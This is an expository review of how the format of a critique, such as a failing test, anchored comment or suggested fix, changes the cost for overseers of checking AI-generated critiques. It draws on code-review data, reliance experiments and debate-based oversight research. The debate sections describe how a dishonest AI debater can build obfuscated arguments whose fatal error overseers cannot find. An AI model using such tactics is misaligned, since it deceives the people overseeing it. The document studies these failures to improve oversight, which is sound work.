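# How the format of a critique changes the cost of checking it

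## Critiques, their formats and the work of checking them

A critique is a claim that a piece of work has a particular fault, together with any support the critic offers. The work may be a computer program, a mathematical proof, a news article or a chatbot's answer, and the critic may be a person or a machine. An overseer then decides whether to accept the claim. The overseer is usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI model, and often could not have found the fault alone.

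A critic can present the same fault in many ways. It can write only "this is wrong", add a paragraph of reasons, or give an example on which the work visibly fails. The format of a critique is how the critic presents it and what comes attached, separate from the fault it alleges. Format changes the checking cost, which is the time and effort an overseer needs to reach a sound decision. Sometimes the overseer runs out of both. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of comparing AI models in which the person checking a critique has a fixed budget and may return "unresolved" as well as "upheld" or "rejected".

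### Code review

Much of the evidence on critiques comes from code review, in which programmers inspect one another's changes before the changes enter a shared program. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, a programmer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Reviewers then read the diff, a comparison of the old and new text. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* describes a layout that shows added lines in green after a plus sign and removed lines in red after a minus sign. A separate tab shows the results of automated tests.

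Reviewers comment on particular lines of a pull request, and the replies beneath a comment form a review thread. A reviewer can also include replacement code in the comment, which the pull request's author can apply directly. According to GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request*, the person who opened the pull request, or anyone with permission to change the project's code, can click "Resolve conversation", which collapses the thread. This matters for any study that counts threads, because the click is not evidence that anyone checked the critique.

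AI systems have strained this arrangement. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its size. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share examined by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a review with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet.

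Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of review had become harder since AI-assisted authoring arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. In the same survey, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, so people who check code now also have to check critiques of it.

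Software is the best-documented case of work that is easier to produce than to check, but it is not the only one. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimated that generating a false news article with the cheapest models cost about 0.1 cents, while having an AI agent fact-check it cost over 20 cents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the gap will widen because computing power drives down the cost of producing output while checking depends on scarce expertise, and that firms under pressure will deploy work without checking it. Better checking tools offer limited help. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, whereas somebody must apply a better verifier to each paper separately. Another way to save effort is to design the work itself to be easier to check, and the format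 of a critique is part of its design.

### One fault in six formats

A small function in the programming language Python is enough to show the differences. It is meant to return the median of a list of numbers:

```
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The second line sorts the list. The third returns the element at position length // 2, where // means "divide and drop the remainder" and Python counts positions from 0. For a list of five numbers, that is position 2, the third element, which is correct. For the list [1, 3], it is position 1, so the function returns 3. The correct answer is 2, because the median of an even number of values is usually defined as the average of the middle two.

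| Format | The critique | What a reader who cannot program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "This function is wrong." | Hunt for the fault without a clue, getting someone to run the function on list after list |
| Paragraph | "With an even number of values, the median is the average of the middle two. This function returns the larger of the two." | Look up the rule for medians, then take the description of the code on trust |
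| Anchored comment | Attached to the third line: "Wrong for even lengths." | Learn what the double slash does and how Python counts positions |
| Argument map | A box, "The function gives wrong medians", with supporting lines from two others: "An even list's median is the average of its middle two values" and "The function returns the larger of the two" | Look up the rule in one supporting box; find some way to test the other |
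| Failing test | Input 1, 3; expected 2; returned 3 | Work out the median of 1 and 3, and run the test |
| Suggested fix | Replacement code for the third line | Judge the old code and the new code |

An anchored comment is a critique attached to the exact line, sentence or step it concerns. It spares a programmer reviewing a thousand changed lines most of the search. It helps a reader who cannot program very little, because that reader's difficulty is understanding the code. An argument map, a diagram with statements in boxes and lines showing which support or oppose which, has a more modest use. It separates the statement anyone can look up from the one that depends on reading code, but the statement about code is still as hard to check as it was in a paragraph.

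The failing test lets the overseer check the critique by doing arithmetic instead of reading the code. The test is a witness, an object that shows a fault and that an overseer can check without reviewing the whole work (Marro and colleagues define the idea formally). For software faults, programmers also use the term reproducer, which is an input or short program that makes the alleged fault appear when run. Here the list 1, 3 is the reproducer. The overseer still needs to know what the function is for. The documentation of Python's *statistics* module describes a standard function, `median_high`, that returns the larger of the two middle values on purpose, as the faulty function does. Someone who wanted the larger value would have to reject the test, because its expected value of 2 would be wrong.

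A suggested fix is replacement text or code that the critic offers along with the critique, and a correct one for the third line looks like this:

```
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

The fix replaces one line with four, so the overseer must decide whether the old line was wrong and whether the new ones are right. For a reader who cannot program, the fix alone is the hardest of the six formats to check, yet the easiest to accept, since accepting it may take one click. Programmers do act more often on comments that include a fix, but that reflects convenience as much as ease of checking. Including the failing test makes the fix easier to check, because the reader can run the test before and after the change, though success on one list does not guarantee success on others.

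### The same formats with a false critique

Suppose a critic instead falsely claims that the function fails on negative numbers. Given the list -3, -1, -2, the function sorts it into -3, -2, -1 and returns -2, the correct median.

Most of the formats can present the false claim about as well as the true one. A bare verdict can use the same words for both. A paragraph making the false claim could read, "Among negative numbers, larger digits mean smaller values, so sorting puts -3 ahead of -1. The function picks its answer by position, and therefore picks from the wrong end of the list." The first sentence is true, and the second is false but sounds expert. A reader who could not check the correct paragraph's description of the code cannot check this one either. An anchored comment can point to the sorting line in support of either claim. The map does slightly better if the critic gives the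 weak step, "reversing the order moves the middle," its own box, because a reader can then write down three numbers and see that reversing them leaves the middle one in place.

The critic has trouble producing a failing test, because the function handles -3, -1, -2 correctly. The critic could misstate the expected value as -1, the middle number of the list as written, but an overseer who knows what a median is will catch that. More subtly, the critic could offer the list -3, -1, for which the function returns -1 instead of the correct -2. This test really does fail, but it fails because the list has two elements, not because the numbers are negative. A failing test can therefore show that the work has a fault even when the critic's diagnosis is wrong, so an overseer who accepts the test still has to check the diagnosis.

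Rejection is also less certain than acceptance. One correct answer on -3, -1, -2 disproves the claim that the function fails on every list of negative numbers, but the function could still fail on some other list. An overseer who rejects the critique is partly relying on the critic being unable to produce a better example.

A suggested fix can make the code worse here. The critic might propose sorting the numbers by their distance from zero. The altered function still returns -2 for -3, -1, -2, so the obvious test passes before and after the change. But it returns 2 for -5, 1, 2, where the median is 1. The original code handled that list correctly, so an overseer who clicked to accept the fix has added a new fault.

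### Telling checking from deferring

Two hypothetical overseers, Ruth and Omar, both receive the correct critique of the median function. Ruth works out that the median of 1 and 3 is 2, runs the function, gets 3 and accepts the critique. Omar accepts it because the critic seems competent. Their decisions would look the same however many correct critiques they received. They differ on the false claim about negative numbers, which Ruth tests on a list and rejects, while Omar accepts it.

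Precision is the share of a critic's critiques that point to real faults. Uptake is the share that people act on or mark as resolved, whether or not they checked them. Over-reliance is accepting wrong claims or advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct claims or advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses both terms this way. Suppose a critic produces 100 critiques, 80 correct and 20 false, so its precision is 80%. Ruth and Omar act on every critique they accept.

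| | Ruth, who checks | Omar, who defers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of 80 correct critiques | 72 | 76 |
| Accepts, of 20 false critiques | 3 | 19 |
| Under-reliance | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Over-reliance | 3 of 20 (15%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Uptake | 75 of 100 (75%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Right decisions | 72 + 17 = 89 | 76 + 1 = 77 |

Omar looks like the better overseer on the correct critiques, and much better on uptake. Only the row for false critiques shows that Omar accepts them as often as correct ones, at a rate of 95%. Over-reliance isn't a sufficient measure by itself either, because a third overseer who rejected everything would have an over-reliance of zero and would be useless.

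Researchers have often measured the less informative quantities. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only 8 reported under-reliance. Reliance is harder to measure from records of everyday code review, because nobody has labelled the false critiques in advance. Researchers have to label them afterwards or vary the advice deliberately, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests.

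An overseer who already suspected the median function may agree with the critique without relying on it. Plain agreement rates cannot distinguish this from reliance, a weakness that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also notes. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision both before and after showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. This test is stricter than the one in the table and leaves out people who were wrong from the start, so over-reliance rates from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

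Deferring can be reasonable. If the critic's precision were 95% and the overseers kept their habits, Omar would make about 90.5 right decisions in 100 and Ruth about 89.8, and Omar would spend no time on any of them. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish outcome-graded reliance, in which each acceptance is judged by whether the advice was correct, from strategy-graded reliance, in which it is judged by whether the adviser could be expected to do better than the person. They prefer the second standard, by which Omar's habit is defensible. But Omar would need to know the critic's precision, which can be learned only if someone checks a fair sample of the critiques.

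Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the value of a right answer. If that is correct, a format that makes checking easier should lead people to accept fewer false critiques while still accepting correct ones. A format that merely persuades would lead them to accept more of both. An average over all cases can hide this difference. In an experiment on AI advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the explanations did not make people measurably better at telling good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance.

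## Theory: why some fault claims are cheap to check

A written explanation can leave an overseer with as much to check as before. A critique can reduce the checking, because confirming one error is a much smaller job than certifying the whole work. An overseer must follow every step to certify a 50-page proof, but one who is told that a step on page 31 divides by zero can start with that step.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* lists the steps in checking a scientific paper. A reader has to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, work out unstated assumptions, check that the evidence supports the claims and judge whether the methods suit the question. A reader who is given a counterexample to a main claim can skip most of these steps.

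AI systems also seem to do better with specific allegations. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared AI systems that voted on a whole solution, up to 64 times, with systems that proposed particular errors and then tested each one. Given the same amount of computation, testing particular errors rejected at least as many wrong solutions as voting at every budget shown, and usually more. This measure doesn't count correct solutions that a system wrongly rejects, which an overseer also needs to avoid.

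### Witnesses and limited budgets

Marro and colleagues call a field "witness-admitting" if wrong answers in it have witnesses that a person can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. A witness might be a counterexample, a failing test, an algebra mistake in one step or two statements that contradict each other. They define a critique more strictly than usual, as a claim together with a witness, so "This function is wrong" would not count on its own.

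Their verifier has a budget, B, and a procedure for checking a witness, w, against a question, q, and an answer, a:

Check(w; q, a, B) = upheld, rejected or unresolved

The verifier must be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness, but it need not uphold every valid one. A mathematician with an hour might uphold a witness that a student with five minutes would leave unresolved, so the effort needed to check a critique depends on the overseer as well as on the critique. Soundness is also a demanding assumption about people, and Omar, who accepts nearly everything, does not meet it.

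A critique in this scheme can make one of three claims. An incorrectness claim is that the answer contains a specific error. An ill-posedness claim is that the question is defective, for instance because it has two readings with different answers. A request for "the median" of a list with an even number of values is arguably ill-posed, since it could mean the average of the middle two values or the larger of them. An obscurity claim is that nobody could check the answer within the budget, and its witness is the gap that prevents checking, such as an undefined symbol or a major unjustified step. A critic who cannot find an error can use an obscurity claim to object to work that hides one.

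### A test on eight models

Marro and colleagues tried this in mathematics. One AI model, the benchmarker, writes a question and answers it. The other models criticise that answer, and a single upheld critique removes the question. If the question survives, another model answers it, and the benchmarker either accepts the answer or criticises it. The two models may then debate the critique for up to five turns each. Models not involved in the dispute judge it, and their verdict stands if unanimous. Otherwise the critique goes to a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, who may use any tool.

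Eight models, ranging from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairings of a question with another model | 2,464 |
| Pairings whose question survived | 1,897 |
| Answers received | 1,819 |
| Answers the benchmarker accepted | 1,201 |
| Answers the benchmarker called incorrect | 618 |
| Critiques the judge models unanimously upheld | 566 |
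| Critiques they unanimously rejected | 10 |
| Critiques that went to people | 44 |

People therefore had to rule on only about 7% of the critiques. Marro and colleagues do not state how those 44 rulings went, but their totals allow an estimate. Benchmarkers won 671 times, and subtracting the 78 cases with no answer and the 566 automatic verdicts leaves about 27 critiques that people upheld. The same subtraction for the answering models leaves about 15 that people rejected. (The published counts disagree by two.) The outcomes were much more evenly split for the critiques that people ruled on than for the rest.

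They were also slow to check. The human work took about 90 hours, and people ruled on 186 claims, including those from trial runs. If the 90 hours cover all 186, each claim took about 29 minutes on average. A witness can narrow what an expert has to read, but checking the claim can still take half an hour.

The judge models that gave the automatic verdicts were told to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation of the critique. This saves effort, but a model that concedes too easily would make false critiques look valid. In one case that Marro and colleagues reproduce, an answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator. The answering model admitted the mistake, and most of the judges cited the admission in upholding the critique. GPT-3.5 voted to reject the critique, although its own explanation said the admission showed the critique was valid.

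Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This gives little support to their view that weak judges can oversee strong models, because people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes, too few to move the ranking much. The test also did little to check whether judges could spot false critiques, since a judge who upheld every critique would have agreed with the final ruling about 96% of the time.

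An answer that survives all this may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues call it "critique-resilient", meaning that these critics, with this verifier and this budget, failed to refute it. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to compare surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%, contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. These rates are only lower bounds on the share of pairs containing a wrong answer, because two models that make the same mistake do not contradict each other.

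### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A critique can be flawed, and so can the reply to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge until they reach a point the judge can settle. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which seems decisive until Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

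Debate can reduce a very large check to a very small one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie between 1 and 50 and how many between 51 and 100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if her two numbers add up to 26, at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that range the same way. After at most seven splits, she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and see that 91 is 7 times 13. For a million numbers, 20 splits would be enough.

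Let q be the question and H a check that the judge can do quickly. A claim that the judge can settle with one witness, x, has the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true". Problems of this kind make up the class NP. If an opponent may answer with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true". If the two sides keep alternating, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

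*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. This is at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Bob's pointer is in effect an anchored comment. It is easy to check because Alice has written out every step and the judge can verify each one separately, but often neither is true of ordinary code.

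*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same narrowing might work in code review. A reviewing AI says that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The coding AI defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the program uses a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the pull request.

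Irving and colleagues were less sure that people could act as the judge. They imagined Alice claiming that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is in Lemma 23.8. Because she said "first", she cannot later retreat to an earlier line. The debaters might then narrow the dispute to an inference that the judge can follow without knowing what the technical terms mean. But people might be bad at checking statements full of words they do not understand, might lose track of a long debate, or might favour whichever side agrees with what they already believe.

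Another difficulty is the assumption of unlimited computing power, which real critics do not have. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with no such limit. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the work is. For a legal contract, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. This requires the debaters to be able to write out a complete argument in steps that a careful person could check. For a pull request, that would mean documentation explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

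### Flaws that nobody can find

These schemes need a critic who can point to the faulty step, and sometimes no critic can. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that such a number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any can pick a number X and argue as follows:

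1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two statements is false. But reliably identifying the false one would amount to factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The honest debater faces the same problem if the dishonest debater splits the range again.

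Barnes and Christiano admit that this example is artificial, and that a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this shape. They worry more about the physics debates, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying. The debater starts from an answer that may be false and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, then repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. There seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw without reading every step.

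Honest and dishonest arguments can look much the same to a judge, who sees a long argument, one debater who calls it reliable and another who says there must be a mistake somewhere. Random checks barely help if a single mistake can be fatal. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Random checks work much better if the conclusion fails only when at least 5% of the steps are wrong. If that many are wrong, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a bad step.

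*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes changing the critic's task to try to answer this objection. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a human judges the last one. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly says whether his probability was too high or too low.

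Suppose Alice has ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, Bob's error falls to about one point, and Alice gains almost nothing by obfuscating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average score low using computation comparable to hers.

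Some correct arguments also lose. Suppose an honest argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives every step a 99.9% chance of being true while denying the conclusion outright, so Alice has no large error to expose. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only stable arguments. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of only 4. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a later version corrected the error.

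Even when the method works, it does not give the overseer a witness. Bob's low probabilities are a reason to distrust the work, but they do not show what is wrong with it. For a pull request, the author must then supply enough reliable tests that the case for the code does not depend on any one of them. An obscurity claim has a similar effect.

Later work suggests that the need for stability is hard to avoid. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that a measure of how easily errors in the smaller answers can flip the conclusion determines exactly which problems this kind of debate can settle efficiently. The proof treats human judgment as a black box that debaters can only query, so a method that used knowledge of how people judge might do better. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the second debater because they doubt that two AI systems would be equally able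 and that one would be truthful, but they reach a similar limit. Their verifier can spot-check human judgments if the result tolerates a small share of errors, but it must check them all if the result depends on every judgment and those judgments have no helpful structure.

### Faults without a short witness

An obfuscated argument at least contains a false step, but other faults have no single place a critic could point to. Marro and colleagues mention subjective evaluation and claims that something exists when nobody has produced an example. Omissions are more common, though some are easy to show. The median function doesn't handle an empty list, and anyone can confirm this by running it on one and seeing it crash. A critic can also point to the place where a proof skips a step.

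A claim that a 100-page policy report ignores an important group of people is harder to check. The critic can name the group, but the overseer would have to read the report to confirm that it is absent. A debate could reduce this work, because the author could refute the claim by citing a page that discusses the group, and failing to cite one would come close to conceding. This would settle whether the group is missing, but whether it should have been included depends on the report's purpose, and the overseer may need to understand most of the report to decide.

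Faults of weight and balance are even harder to check. A review of the evidence might describe every study accurately and still rely too heavily on the weak ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise how the evidence adds up and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they doubt that this would work when the pieces of evidence combine in complicated ways. On matters of taste, such as whether an essay is dull or a variable has an ugly name, two overseers can agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts, so an example can clarify the complaint without settling it.

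### What a check costs and when it pays

Even a witness takes time to check. Suppose each check takes t minutes and always gives the right answer, and that the critic's precision is p. An overseer then has to check 1/p critiques on average to confirm one real fault, which takes t/p minutes. With illustrative values of t = 6 and p = 0.3, that is 20 minutes. Doubling the precision to 0.6 reduces this to 10 minutes. With precision still at 0.3, shortening each check to 2 minutes reduces it to just under 7 minutes.

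This assumes that true and false critiques take equally long to check. Often they don't, because a failing test can confirm a fault at once, while a vague false claim can take a long search to rule out. If a critic is wrong more often than right, a format that shortens the checks on false critiques saves more time than one that shortens the checks on true critiques by the same amount. With a precision of 0.3, for example, there are more than two false critiques for every true one. If a new format cut the check from 6 minutes to 2 only for true critiques, the overseer would still spend 16 minutes per confirmed fault. If it did so only for false critiques, the overseer would spend about 10.7 minutes.

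An overseer can also act on a critique without checking it. Suppose acting on a false critique wastes 30 minutes. If p = 0.9, one critique in ten is false, so acting without checking wastes 3 minutes on average. Checking first saves time only if it takes less than 3 minutes.

| Precision | Cost of each confirmed fault, at 6 minutes a check | Checking before acting pays if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|
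| 30% | 20 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 60% | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 6.7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 6.3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 99% | 6.1 minutes | 18 seconds |

A six-minute check is worth doing with the 30% critic but not with the 90% critic. As critics become more accurate, deferring to them becomes more tempting unless checks also become quicker. The stakes matter just as much. If accepting a false critique introduced a security hole that took 30 hours to repair, a check of up to three hours would be worthwhile even at 90% precision.

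An imperfect check is worth less time. Ruth catches 85% of false critiques, so at 90% precision and the original 30 minutes, her limit falls from 3 minutes to about 2.5. Counting the correct critiques she wrongly rejects would lower it further.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a related rule for someone who can either follow an AI's advice or work out the answer alone. Let P<sub>AI</sub> and P<sub>H</sub> be the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ the cost of the person's effort, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. A rational person who trusts the AI follows it whenever

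P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the person would be right 90% of the time alone, and would give up a tenth of the combined reward and penalty to avoid the effort. It is then rational to follow any AI that is right at least 80% of the time, even if the person would be more accurate alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people make this trade-off by having them solve mazes with an AI's help.

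*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar reasoning to workers who check AI output. Its model predicts that if workers know how often the AI errs and still find checking worthwhile, a more accurate AI will mainly save them time, since they will check less and miss about as many errors as before. Making the output easier to verify, for example with sources or tests, should reduce the time spent and the errors missed. Workers who trust the AI too much should become faster but do worse work, and an employer who measures only speed would mistake this for an improvement.

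## Experiments on explanations, evidence and citations

To test whether easier checking reduces over-reliance on AI, researchers have given people AI recommendations, some of them wrong, and varied the supporting material. Most of these recommendations were answers to questions, not critiques. The results may not always apply to critiques, because someone checking a critique has to understand the work being critiqued as well as the claim about it.

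### Checking a path through a maze

Most experiments before 2023 found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance on AI, and some found that they increased it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that in those experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, an AI's list of calories for each ingredient does little to help someone guess the calories in a photographed meal, because judging the list is about as hard as judging the meal.

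They therefore chose a task in which checking could be much easier than solving. Each participant saw a maze with a start and four exits, and had to say which exit the start led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so participants could check the path by following it and looking for a crossing, instead of exploring the many dead ends in a maze of 50 by 50 squares.

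The table shows the estimated differences in over-reliance from the first four studies, with 95% intervals. A positive number means people accepted more wrong recommendations in the first of the two conditions.

| Study | People | Conditions compared | Difference in over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | No path, drawn path (small mazes) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | | No path, drawn path (medium mazes) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
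| 1 | | No path, drawn path (large mazes) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | 340 | Path in words, drawn path (medium mazes) | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | | Path in words, drawn path (large mazes) | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | 286 | No path, path that stops at the wall (large mazes) | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent, bonus of 50 cents (large mazes) | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | | No path, drawn path (large mazes) | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

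The scale appears to be log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation in a large maze in the first study were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it. An increase of that size would, for example, raise over-reliance from about 15% to 50%. In small mazes the path made no detectable difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted this because their pilot testers had solved all the small mazes without help. They had also expected an effect in medium mazes but did not find a clear one.

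The second study tests format most directly. Some participants got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze instead of a line drawn on it. The list contained the same information but was laborious to follow. People who got the list accepted more wrong recommendations than people who got the line, and did no better than people who got no path. A critic can therefore give an overseer all the information needed for a check and still not help, if the information takes too much work to use.

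The third study made the AI's mistakes easier to notice. For 16 people, the path stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody in that group accepted a wrong recommendation. The blue line works like a comment anchored to the AI's mistake, so it is the closest thing to a critique in the maze experiments. But those 15 people saw only about 45 wrong recommendations in total, so the true acceptance rate could be several percent. The blue line was also always right, and participants had practised with feedback beforehand. They could have learned that blue meant "wrong" without looking for the wall, and they might have accepted a false blue line just as readily.

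The last two studies tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against money. When a correct maze earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. In the fifth study, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's recommendation for 100 credits and doing it for less pay with the path included. The study adjusted the lower offer after their choices until they were close to having no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in a medium maze than in a small one (interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a drawn path than for one in words (10 to 28). The formats they would pay most for were also the ones that reduced over-reliance. However, 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, so the sums were tiny.

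### When the overseer does not know the answer

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. This task has no rule as clear as the one everyone knows for mazes, that a path may not cross a wall. A simple AI model recommended an answer, and was wrong on 5 of 19 biographies. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against the recommendation.

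Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty of a biography by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular profession, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography on which 84% of people agree scores 0.2, and one on which 52% agree scores 0.6.

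People who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong recommendations on easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and had disappeared by the hardest ones. The statistical support for this pattern is modest. The change with difficulty was significant for agreement with wrong recommendations (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), and follow-up tests within the easy, medium and hard groups found no significant differences. Wrong recommendations misled some people even on the easiest biographies, with or without highlights.

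The tasks and explanations differed in ways that may explain why this looks like the opposite of the maze result, in which explanations helped only when the task was hard. A large maze takes a lot of work, but a patient person will eventually be certain of the answer. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits more than one profession, and extra effort may not settle which is right. A path shows whether an exit is the right one, whereas highlighted words show only what influenced the model. A reader can see that "clinic" influenced it and still not know whether the biography describes a physician or a psychologist.

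An overseer who knows less than the critic may be in either position. If the critique is the failing test for the median function, an overseer who knows what a median is resembles a person checking a path through a large maze, while one who doesn't is closer to a person reading a hard biography. Fok and Weld take a similar condition from research on group problem-solving, which is that members who cannot solve a problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution when they see one. A critique's format can reduce the work of checking much more easily than it can supply this knowledge.

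Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. They sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five experiments where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 had this result, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the results were already public, so knowing the results could have influenced it.

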